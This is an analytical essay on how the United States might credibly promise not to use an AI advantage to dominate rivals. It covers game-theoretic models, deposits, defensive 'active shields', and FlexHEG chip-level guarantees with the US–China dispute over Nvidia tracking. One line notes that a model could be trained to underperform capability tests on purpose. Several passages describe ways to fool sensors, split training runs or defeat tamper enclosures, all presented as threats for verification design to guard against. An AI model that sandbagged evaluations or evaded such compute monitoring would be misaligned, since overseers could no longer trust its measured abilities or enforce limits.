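A penalty has to deter America even if it becomes much richer and more secure than it was when it agreed to the penalty. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI made the economy 20 times larger, a penalty equal to 5 per cent of national income today would equal only a quarter of one per cent. America's present behaviour is also a poor guide to how it would act then, because other states can still retaliate today.

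The other difficulty Patell and Guest describe is the type shift problem. In game theory, a state's "type" is something about it that others cannot see, in this case how much it would want to dominate them. Standard models assume that the type never changes, so a state only has to reveal it once. But real governments' intentions change. Rivals might be especially suspicious of a state with a decisive advantage because nobody has held that much power before, so no official's record shows how they would use it.

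### A game in three steps

Patell and Guest adapt models by Fearon and Powell into a short game:

1. The United States chooses a penalty, m, that it will suffer if it later dominates its rival. It knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival does not.
2. The rival sees the penalty and either starts a preventive war or waits.
3. If the rival waits, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and either uses it to dominate the rival or holds back.

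| Outcome | United States | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival starts a war | −c | −c |
| The United States dominates | V_D − m if aggressive, −m if restrained | −V_B |
| The United States holds back | 0 | 0 |

Here c is what each side loses from the war, V_D is what an aggressive United States gains from domination, and V_B is what the rival loses from being dominated. V_B is larger than c, so a rival certain of being dominated would rather fight now.

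A restrained government has no reason to dominate. An aggressive one holds back only if the penalty, m, is at least as large as its gain from domination, V_D. Hypothetically, if domination is worth 80 to an aggressive government, a penalty of 80 is enough to stop it but 60 is not. The rival also has to estimate V_D, and guessing high would be safest.

A large enough penalty works without revealing anyone's intentions. An aggressive government accepts it too, because refusing would lead to war, and then holds back because domination is no longer worth the penalty. The rival can therefore wait without knowing which kind of government it faces.

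The United States could instead try to prove its good intentions by paying a large cost immediately, which can work in an ordinary crisis. A country that mobilises its army at great expense shows that it cares about the dispute, because a country that cared less would not pay. Game theorists call this a sunk cost because the state can't recover it, whatever it does next.

Sunk costs cannot separate a restrained state from an aggressive one here, because the aggressive state gains more from being trusted. Suppose that a war would cost the United States 30 and that the rival will attack unless it sees the payment. A restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 110, because it would avoid the war and also gain 80 from domination. An aggressive government would therefore pay any price that a restrained one would, so the rival cannot learn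 from the payment which kind it faces. The payment does not discourage domination either, because the money is gone whether or not the state goes on to dominate. The same is true of costs that a state must keep paying whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.

There is one odd exception for penalties that depend on behaviour. An aggressive government might be so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight a war now than leave its advantage unused. It would refuse a penalty of at least V_D + c (110 in the example), which would reveal that it is aggressive. The rival would then attack, so exposing the government would not prevent the war.

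### How much risk a rival will accept

To model type shift, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained government turns aggressive before the third step with probability p. The rival expects to lose p × V_B if it waits and c if it attacks, so it waits only if p ≤ c/V_B.

Suppose the rival's loss would be 30 from war and 100 from subjugation. At a 20 per cent chance of later aggression, the expected loss from waiting is 20, so the rival waits. At 40 per cent, it is 40, so the rival attacks. The promise therefore has to keep the perceived chance of aggression at or below 30 per cent.

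Patell and Guest present this as a way an otherwise sufficient penalty can fail. But in their own model, a penalty of at least V_D would stop a government that turned aggressive later just as it would stop one that was aggressive from the start. The 30 per cent limit matters when the penalty is too small, or when the rival suspects that it might be. It makes more sense to treat p as the chance that the United States will want to dominate and that nothing will stop it. Even an unreliable penalty can then prevent a war. If the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that the United States turns aggressive, and a 40 per cent chance that the penalty would then fail, the combined risk is 20 per cent, which is below the limit, so the rival waits.

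The limit also depends heavily on how much the rival would lose by attacking. If it would lose only 5 by sabotaging American data centres, it would do so whenever p exceeded 5 per cent. If its only option were a nuclear war in which it would lose 90, it would tolerate a 90 per cent chance of later aggression. The American promise therefore has to be more convincing when the rival can carry out sabotage with smaller losses.

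### Deposits that a state gets back

A reducible cost is one that a state pays in advance and can later recover, partly or wholly, depending on what it does. The usual example is a government that builds bomb shelters to show it is willing to fight. The shelters cost money now but save lives if there is a war. Patell and Guest reverse this, so that the state recovers its money by keeping the peace. The United States might hand assets to a third party and lose them if it tried to dominate a rival. Unlike a damaged reputation, this penalty does not depend on whether voters or foreign governments care about a broken promise.

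The condition is still V_D ≤ m, so a deposit large enough to deter a dominant state would be enormous, and politicians would struggle to approve it. To keep the deposit effective, Patell and Guest suggest adding to it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government bent on domination seems unlikely to stop just to avoid losing artefacts.

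The parties also have to decide when the deposit is returned. If the United States gets its assets back on a fixed day, it can behave well until then and attack the day after. Setting the date several years after the United States reaches some level of AI capability would at least give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. The assets could stay on deposit indefinitely if the United States could still use them, as it could with AI chips kept abroad.

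A dominant state might take the deposit back by force. To prevent this, the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack on the rival. The United States would then have to strike the rival and the holder at once, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

### Weapons that fire only in defence

A foreclosure guarantee removes the option to dominate from the third step of the game, so there is no penalty to set, and neither V_D nor the government's intentions matter. It could work by limiting what AI systems can or will do. But dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general ones, so developers would have to find and suppress them rather than leave them out. The limit could instead be built into the weapons that AI helps design.

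Patell and Guest take the idea of "active shields" from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler argued that defence has traditionally required weapons that are also useful for attack. An active shield would stay locked until its sensors detected an enemy attack. Unlike the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, which restrained officers and allies, this lock would restrain the government itself.

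A rival would have to be confident that a weapon was a shield, that nobody could remove the lock, and that the United States was not building unlocked replacements. Shields would also have to make up enough of the American arsenal, or the United States could attack with the rest. Even imperfect shields would make the rival much safer if a first strike would probably fail while a defence would probably succeed.

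The hardest condition to meet is that neither side can fool the sensors. The United States could stage an attack on itself to unlock its weapons. A rival could hide a real attack, keeping the shields locked while its missiles arrived. Both governments would know this during the negotiations, and each might push for a test it privately knew how to cheat.

Simpler rules may be easier to agree on and check. Patell and Guest give the example of a long-range missile that disables itself if it enters the rival's airspace. The missile only has to detect its location, not who started the war, though false navigation signals might still give it the wrong position. It also could not retaliate inside the rival's airspace, so this rule would suit weapons that defend territory much better than it would suit a nuclear deterrent.

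### Assets that disable themselves

Automatic degradation penalises a first strike rather than preventing it. If sensors detected an American first strike, the mechanism would lock, damage or destroy valuable American assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest give the toy example of a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. Negotiators could choose how much to disable and for how long.

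This is another penalty, so the assets would have to be worth at least V_D to the United States. The evidence that triggers it would have to be reliable, and the government would have to be unable to build substitutes outside the mechanism. Patell and Guest suggest that trying to build substitutes could itself trigger the penalty, but they consider this even more speculative.

Both sides would again have reasons to deceive the sensors, but in the opposite direction:

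| Mechanism | What the United States might do | What its rival might do |
|---|---|---|
| Active shield | Fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons | Hide a real attack to keep the weapons locked |
| Automatic degradation | Hide its own first strike to avoid the penalty | Fake an American first strike to trigger the penalty |

Whether it is easier to hide an event or to fake one depends on the sensors. Hiding an event may require only jamming, whereas faking one may require forging a message that passes cryptographic checks. But Patell and Guest think that if the sensors rely on physical evidence, such as radar or seismic readings, it may be easier to cause a false alarm than to suppress every sign of a real attack.

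A false alarm could be disastrous. To deter an aggressive government, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from domination, and an innocent United States would suffer all of it. A rival that learned to fake the trigger could cripple American AI without fighting a war. The agreement could give someone the power to halt the penalty, as the Security Council could halt the snapback, but a dominant United States might then find a way to use that power to escape punishment.

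### Smaller steps

The United States could start on less drastic measures now. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of caution about using force, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. In the model, these measures mostly lower p, the chance that the United States will turn aggressive and nothing will stop it.

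The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never became law, would have required the president to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict. It defined such a conflict partly by whether members of the armed forces would be in combat for more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end within a day, so a president could argue that the requirement did not apply.

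The Pentagon could also stop placing weapons developed with AI in its most secretive category of weapons programme, which it can reveal to only a handful of people in Congress. But a special rule for such weapons might lead a rival to think that the United States already had them or soon would, and so increase the fear the rule was meant to calm.

### How worried a rival is likely to be

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be hard to make credible if a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. It might still be possible, but only with a lot of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree today to deposits, shields or self-disabling assets, which would mean giving up part of its sovereignty, and they are not sure that it should. They also worry that a country known to be able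 to bind itself could come under pressure to make unreasonable commitments.

They are more optimistic about a rival with realistic doubts. With the earlier figures, a rival that saw a 50 per cent chance of the United States gaining a decisive advantage would wait even if it saw a 60 per cent chance of Washington then abusing that advantage. The combined risk would be 30 per cent, which is just within the limit. The reassurance a rival needs therefore depends partly on how likely it thinks a decisive advantage is and how attractive a preventive attack looks.

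Several researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, addressed these questions in 2026. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small, uneven steps, with some discoveries needing years of testing and manufacturing before they become useful. If so, a rival would never face a single moment at which it had to attack or submit. In February he saw little sign that the American or Chinese government expected such a moment, though he accepts that a sudden breakthrough could change their minds.

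Mazarr also doubts that a preventive attack would work. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and he thinks neither could hit the other's without nuclear weapons. In the model, however, a preventive war succeeds. If the rival lost 30 by attacking and had only an even chance of stopping the American programme, it would gain half as much from the attack and would tolerate a p of up to 60 per cent instead of 30.

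I find the argument about targets stronger than the one about gradual progress.

Slow progress avoids the sudden jump in power that makes war most likely in Powell's account, but it gives a worried state time to prepare an attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Guest works, notes that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the most rapid advances took months or years.

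*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, is less hopeful. Root models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both sides choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Shared dangers, such as the misuse or spread of advanced AI, could give the two countries a reason to cooperate. These results follow from the payoffs Root assigns, so they show how a war could start but not how likely one is.

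Some of the disagreement is only about the word "restraint". In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen also recommend restraint, by which they mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy. They argue that China's pursuit of AI does not threaten America's existence, partly because nuclear deterrence keeps the country secure. An American government that believed this would have less reason to seek domination. But Lonergan and Jensen still want the United States to try to lead the world in AI, and China could not tell from a troop withdrawal what the United States might do with that lead.

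Mazarr's own proposal starts with a different pledge, in which the United States and China each promise not to attack the other's AI programme. This would bind the state that is falling behind as well as the one ahead. He does not think the two countries trust each other enough for pledges to suffice, so he relies mainly on making attacks less likely to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons.

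Resilience could make a preventive attack less tempting, but it can also make it harder to reassure a rival. Mazarr suggests, among other things, hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI system. Hidden data centres would make it much harder for a rival to rule out secret AI systems, and therefore to believe a foreclosure guarantee.

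## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: rules enforced by the chip

A foreclosure guarantee needs a device that can block a forbidden use of AI and that a rival can check. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a design for such a device. It adds a small processor to an AI chip and seals the two together so that the chip's owner can't remove the processor. The processor compares the chip's work with agreed rules and can either report the result or stop the chip.

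The idea came from the AI researcher David Dalrymple. A memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), gave an early version, and ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned three longer reports. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), starts from a problem familiar from warhead inspections. The major powers would struggle to find an inspector they all trusted to examine everything in a state's data centres and tell its rivals only whether it was complying. The processor would do that job instead. Like the information barrier that Britain and Norway built, it would have access to secrets but show only a pass or a fail. It would also work continuously and could stop a violation.

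### The processor and the box around it

The guarantee processor, as the reports call it, would ideally sit on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. It could then record the traffic, encrypt whatever leaves and cut the chip off. The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), favours putting it in the network card, which connects chips to the rest of the data centre. Owners can swap a network card without redesigning the AI chip, and Amazon already uses its own cards to keep customers' work separate.

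In Nvidia's large racks, 72 chips exchange data over faster internal links that bypass the network card, so the processor would have to read those chips' memory directly. Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker might be able to fake the readings.

They consider four ways to check a chip's work against a rule:

- The processor keeps detailed logs for human auditors, who would then see a developer's secrets.
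- It guesses the type of work from outward signs such as power use and network traffic. This protects secrets but produces false alarms, and a determined state could disguise its work.
- The developer declares each mathematical operation, and the processor redoes a random sample to see whether the answers match.
- Developers can reach the chip only through software that lacks the forbidden functions, which restricts legitimate work too.

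Petrie and Aarne would put the most research into declared operations. They want a processor fast enough to redo the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. If this processor rechecked one operation in 192 at random, a state that falsified 1,000 operations would have a 99.5 per cent chance of getting caught.

FlexHEG could enforce rules about the computation itself, such as a limit on the size of a training run, but not rules about what people do with the result. A model that searches for flaws in a computer system does the same calculations whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. FlexHEG could therefore limit the AI systems a state builds, but it could not directly stop the state from using permitted ones to dominate a rival.

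The owner has the chip in its own building and can try to take it apart. A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows damage, may be enough if the chip only has to report. If the chip has to enforce a rule, the enclosure must disable it before anyone can bypass the processor, because a state that openly abandons a treaty does not care whether the damage shows.

One design runs a fine conductive mesh through the walls of the chip's enclosure. Sensors detect the electrical change if someone cuts the mesh, and a battery keeps them working if the power is disconnected. When the sensors detect a cut, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip with a surge of stored voltage. More experimental versions would burn out the circuits with nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat. Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct trigger separate from the guarantee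 processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

AI chips are hard to seal in an enclosure. Each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure or carry heat away from it. The chips also fail often. Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 chips, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians cannot keep opening sealed enclosures to replace failed chips, so operators might have to install spares inside.

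Existing products show that strong enclosures are possible for smaller devices. In April 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest American security rating for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They could not estimate the cost per chip, which matters because a state that wanted to exceed a limit on training would have to open thousands.

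### What attestation proves

Each guarantee processor would hold a private key, a secret number that stays inside the device, and use it to sign statements, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement need not include the exact number or anything about the model's design. It can also identify the device's firmware, the software built into it, so a rival can learn which rules the device is running.

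The rival can trust the signature only as far as it trusts that the key belongs to a genuine device. Chip makers can supply a list of genuine keys, but then everyone has to trust the chip makers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every state monitoring the factory publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them. Someone who stole a key from inside a device could still sign false statements that looked genuine.

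Like a warhead inspection, attestation depends on the owner's cooperation. If a state stopped providing signed statements, its rivals would have to respond with sanctions or by abandoning the limits. A rule that the chip enforces does not depend on that response.

### A cap on a training run, from start to finish

Suppose two states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. One of them has 25,000 chips that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If all of the chips trained one model, they would reach the cap in about 116 days. The state could claim that four-fifths of them were answering users' questions, and an ordinary inspector might struggle to tell that all of them were training the model.

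Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to count:

1. The operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the others, or asks an outside authority to approve the group and supply them. The processors then encrypt the traffic so that only approved chips can read it.
2. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each processor starts a new session with its count at zero.
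3. During training, each processor counts its own chip's operations. Whenever the chip sends data, the processor attaches a log of every chip that has contributed to the data and how many operations each has done.
4. The processor that receives the data adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.
5. Each processor adds up its log and halts the work when the total reaches 10²⁶.
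6. If training finishes below the cap, the processor signs a certificate that goes with the model.

The log prevents double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the returned count of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log lists 2,000 for the first chip and 1,000 for the second, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that AI chips normally exchange.

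A developer could try to cheat by stopping just below the cap, saving the half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as ordinary data. One defence is to let in large amounts of outside data only after an auditor has confirmed what it is. Another is to make the data wait. With a three-month delay, ten runs in a row could still add up to 10²⁷ operations, but the nine waits would take 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and get 30.)

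The count could still miss some operations. If a chip fails to produce a useful training example and sends nothing on, the operations it used may never enter another chip's log. A bigger problem is that algorithms keep improving, so a cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow more capable models every year. To keep the same limit on what AI can do, the states would have to lower the cap enforced by chips already in use.

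### Who signs the rules

Whoever can change the rules on a chip has power over its owner. FlexHEG could divide this power by requiring several governments to sign each rule change, whereas the United States alone held the codes to the locks on its nuclear weapons.

The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests a small group of major states or blocs as approvers. A guarantee processor would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chip would lock if its owner had not installed a replacement, so a state could not keep looser rules by ignoring an update.

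As with the snapback, the result of doing nothing is decided in advance, and here no official has to carry it out. But the approvers may fail to agree on new rules, and every chip would then lock. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the old rules. With three blocs, every choice of how many has a drawback:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | What could go wrong |
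|---|---|
| Three | Any bloc can lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign. |
| Two | Two blocs can sign an extension, keep it from the third and lock the third's chips. |
| One | A bloc can agree to stricter rules but secretly keep the old ones on some of its own chips. |

A bloc that refused to sign would normally lock its own chips too. But if it had secretly found a way around the device, it could disable its rivals' chips and keep using its own. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each bloc's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, which might prevent secret extensions. They leave the details to further research.

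The states could vote instead. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, a state with three votes could not block it. The other states could then pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by that state. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason. But with vetoes, the rules can be only as strict as the most lenient veto holder will accept.

Designers could build some protections into the device from the start. The device might always allow small computations, whatever later rules said, but if this permanent mode had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the owner's cooperation. The device might instead accept only changes that loosened the rules, but then states could not tighten them in response to a new danger. A general ban on unfair rules would be harder to implement, because programmers would have to define "unfair" precisely enough for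 a chip to check.

FlexHEG could also require each chip to have an operating licence that must be renewed regularly. A government that issued the licences could shut down the chips of one company or one country by declining to renew them. The separate trigger on the enclosure would not prevent this, since a chip would stop when its licence ran out.

Aarne and Petrie accept that such a global system would have "significant potential for abuse." They propose limiting enforcement to specialised AI chips and requiring several states to agree to any change. They also argue that governments that came to see AI as comparable to nuclear technology would impose some oversight anyway, and that FlexHEG could make it less intrusive. That may be right, but less intrusive oversight would not help a country whose rivals held all the signing keys.

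### A device that neither side can rig

Dividing up the signatures achieves nothing if the guarantee processor has a backdoor. But this processor can be much smaller and simpler than the AI chip, so its designers could publish the full design and let foreign experts check randomly chosen processors against it.

In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) argued that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs, citing HACMS, an American military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017. The physical enclosure is harder to trust because engineers have no comparable way to prove that it is secure. Aarne and Petrie think rivals may have to design it together and justify each choice to one another.

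If the blocs cannot work together, each could supply its own processor, and the device would run only when the two processors agreed. Neither bloc could then evade the rules through a backdoor in its own processor. But this arrangement would make sabotage easier, because either bloc could stop the chip by making its processor disagree.

The factory could also build something different from the published design. Aarne and Petrie suggest having inspectors on site, sending devices to randomly chosen testing centres and thoroughly examining about one finished device in a thousand. If a state slipped in 1,000 rigged devices, there would be a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of them. The chance would rise to 99 per cent with 5,000 rigged devices but fall to 1 per cent with ten. Sampling therefore protects much better against secretly training a large model than against stealing one,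 which might take a single rigged device.

### Keeping a balance of power

Aarne and Petrie describe two promises that a state pulling ahead in AI might make. A balance of power guarantee would prevent it from getting too far ahead. A sovereignty guarantee would let it get ahead but prevent it from using AI to threaten other states' security, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

The cap on training is the simplest way to preserve a balance, but it would not be enough. A state with more chips could use them to run AI systems that research better algorithms, and so build stronger models within the cap. States could also limit the total number of chips each one had. This would require tracking chip production, but not FlexHEG. Or they could limit models' scores on tests of ability. Scores would be a more direct measure of what states care about, but a developer could train a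 model to do badly on the tests on purpose.

The leading state could instead share its models by sending them to FlexHEG chips in the rival's own data centres, where the rival could use them privately but not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. As in Fearon's model, the rising state would be giving away some of the sources of its strength. The leading state could still cut the rival off if the chips lock when their rules expire and it can block both new rules and extensions. The access would be irrevocable, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, only if the device always allowed that model to run. Aarne and Petrie think early versions would struggle to include such a permanent exception.

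Another option is a mutual veto. Each bloc could prevent the largest new training runs, or withhold the licences for much of the other's computing power. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often. It is meant to give the weaker side some leverage when it asks the leader to slow down or share its technology.

Leading states would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because they could keep most of the benefits of their AI, but this guarantee would be very hard to verify. States can ban a known threat, such as advanced missile defence, but rivals would have to monitor a country's entire research effort to rule out new weapons invented with AI's help. By the time such a weapon appeared, the weaker state might have little left to bargain with. It may therefore demand a balance of power guarantee early, while it still has some military and economic leverage. Aarne and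 Petrie call both types of guarantee "relatively radical, speculative ideas."

### Would states keep to the agreement?

A state might join such an agreement and then secretly break it. To see when this would pay, Aarne and Petrie give the agreement a value of 1 to each side, and give both losing the AI race and a shared catastrophe a value of 0. A state has no reason to break the agreement first if:

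U × (1 − D) × P < 1

Here U is the value of winning the race, D is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The agreement holds as long as cheating gives a state less than a 74 per cent chance of winning.

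The result depends heavily on the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. They say a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10. At a value of 5, with the same risk of catastrophe, even a 23 per cent chance of winning would make cheating worthwhile, so the agreement would fail between equal rivals.

The model also treats defeat by a human rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If such a defeat had a value of 0.3, the limit in their main example would fall from 74 to 68 per cent.

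A state that is already ahead may not join the agreement. With the original figures, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would value the race at 1.08 and stay out. If it thought the risk of catastrophe was 20 per cent, it would value the race at 0.96 and join. The weaker side could also offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement in which chips only report would probably be more stable than one in which they enforce the rules. If a state stops complying with a reporting agreement, its rivals can respond in kind immediately. If the chips enforce the rules and one state finds a flaw, it can race ahead while its rivals' chips remain restricted. Stronger enforcement can therefore increase the reward for being the only state able to break the rules. They make an exception for cases where a short burst of unrestricted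 computing, perhaps lasting hours, could bring a decisive advantage, because reports would then come too late. In 2025, they did not find such cases very plausible.

### Chips without the device

Even if every new AI chip had a guarantee processor, millions of older chips would not. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these older chips, based on manufacturers' sales records and government registers. Owners would register the chips, and inspectors would check some at random to make sure nobody had gathered them into a large unregistered cluster. Some chips could also be returned to have a guarantee processor fitted.

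A small number of multinational companies own most of the chips and keep them in large data centres, so the census could probably find the great majority, but it could not prove that a government had no secret data centre. Powerful gaming cards would probably be exempt, because recalling them from millions of homes would be impractical and a buyer who collected enough to matter would attract attention.

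Older chips would gradually matter less. Petrie and Aarne cite figures from the research institute Epoch AI suggesting that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Better algorithms would slow this decline by letting old chips do more. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same algorithms also help whoever has the most computing power, so the largest developers should stay ahead and could use their models for defence. This argument supports governing the most advanced AI, but a fixed level of dangerous ability could still become available on fewer and older chips.

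### How soon it could be ready

The quickest version of FlexHEG would also be the easiest to evade. Petrie and Aarne compare four options:

| What changes | When it could be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the computers that manage the chips | Soon, using existing security features | It can record how chips are used, but the owner can run different software instead. |
| Firmware on existing chips | 2 to 4 years, if integration is straightforward | It needs the manufacturer's help, and a precisely timed voltage pulse may let an attacker install other firmware. |
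| A new network card or other added part | 2 to 4 years, if integration is straightforward | An attacker may find it easier to separate from the AI chip. |
| A processor built into new AI chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years until these chips replace older ones in advanced AI work | It cannot be added to existing chips. |

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build this decade. But they estimated that chips with the system built in would not replace older chips before the end of 2028, even if a manufacturer had started work when the report came out in April 2025. They therefore recommended starting with a modified network card and a tamper-evident enclosure.

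They estimate that developing a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. By their estimates, building the separate parts would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. When the system is running, encrypting the traffic that leaves a server would use about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100's computing capacity, and encrypting the faster links between chips would use about 3 per cent. As a rough guide, they think companies might normally accept a 1 to 2 per cent increase in costs, or 5 per cent if regulations required it.

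A FlexHEG prototype takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. These can help identify what the chip is doing, and are hard to fake without physically altering the equipment. But much more work is needed before such a device could count operations across thousands of chips or stop a training run at a set limit.

Some of the other parts were in commercial development in April 2025. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using security features already present in processors to develop signed records of how a model was trained. Nvidia's version of these features could not yet cover a job spread over several servers, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Washington think tank IFP, also argues for developing hardware that can verify claims about AI without exposing secrets.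 The essay belongs to a collection of projects that IFP says still "need people to build them."

Petrie and colleagues expect some readers to find FlexHEG excessive for the problems AI causes today, and others to think it would arrive too late for the problems they fear. They reply to the first group that the device is meant for future dangers and that hardware takes years to develop. They reply to the second that partial versions would still be useful. For example, a few trusted chips could test a finished model and produce results both sides believed, and better security would help protect model weights from theft. These are good reasons to fund the research. But if governments wait for a crisis before ordering the device, even a version built as an added part would take two to four years, and until then they would have to rely on seals, cameras, inspectors and spies.

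## The dispute over tracking and shut-off functions in Nvidia chips

Nobody has yet installed a FlexHEG on a state's AI chips, but the United States and China have already disagreed over much simpler functions. American lawmakers want advanced chips sold abroad to report their location. Chinese officials suspect that Washington could track or shut down the chips Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, the American firm that leads the market. Nvidia denies that its chips contain any such controls. The dispute gives some idea of how a state reacts to control functions in chips that a rival designed.

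### From a smuggling bill to a back-door allegation

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, mainly to catch restricted chips that smugglers were diverting to China. The original text (U.S. Senate, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Licensed exporters would have to report any credible sign that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

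The bill also required Commerce to study further functions, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Commerce could consider functions that served any national security or foreign policy objective it chose, and would then have to require any function it judged appropriate. A Chinese official could reasonably think that the bill would lead to a remote shut-off, although it did not order one.

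On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited the calls in Congress for tracking and said American AI experts had described as mature the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents, but published no technical evidence that the H20 had a back door.

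Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, responded to both Washington and Beijing in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He did not object to optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

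Some critics of the bill apply the same argument to tracking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location functions could weaken the systems that American and allied customers run on these chips.

### Optional software becomes compulsory for some

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips. A program on the customer's servers collects readings and sends them to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the program as open source and read-only, so it reports on the chips without controlling them. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it could tell which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*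 (2026).

Meanwhile, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Bill Huizenga's office (*Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting such chips needs to be confident that they will not reach the Chinese military. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

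Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and the company did not confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

By June the bill was milder. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), allows a year instead of 180 days. Commerce could accept regular on-site audits or statements from a trusted company in place of location checks over a network. The study of ways to modify stolen chips is gone. A new clause says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require functions that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".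 (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.)

Nvidia could reasonably count that clause as a success, but it offers foreign buyers limited reassurance. The clause means Congress is not requiring a kill switch, but it does not forbid one, and it leaves the government's other powers over exports intact.

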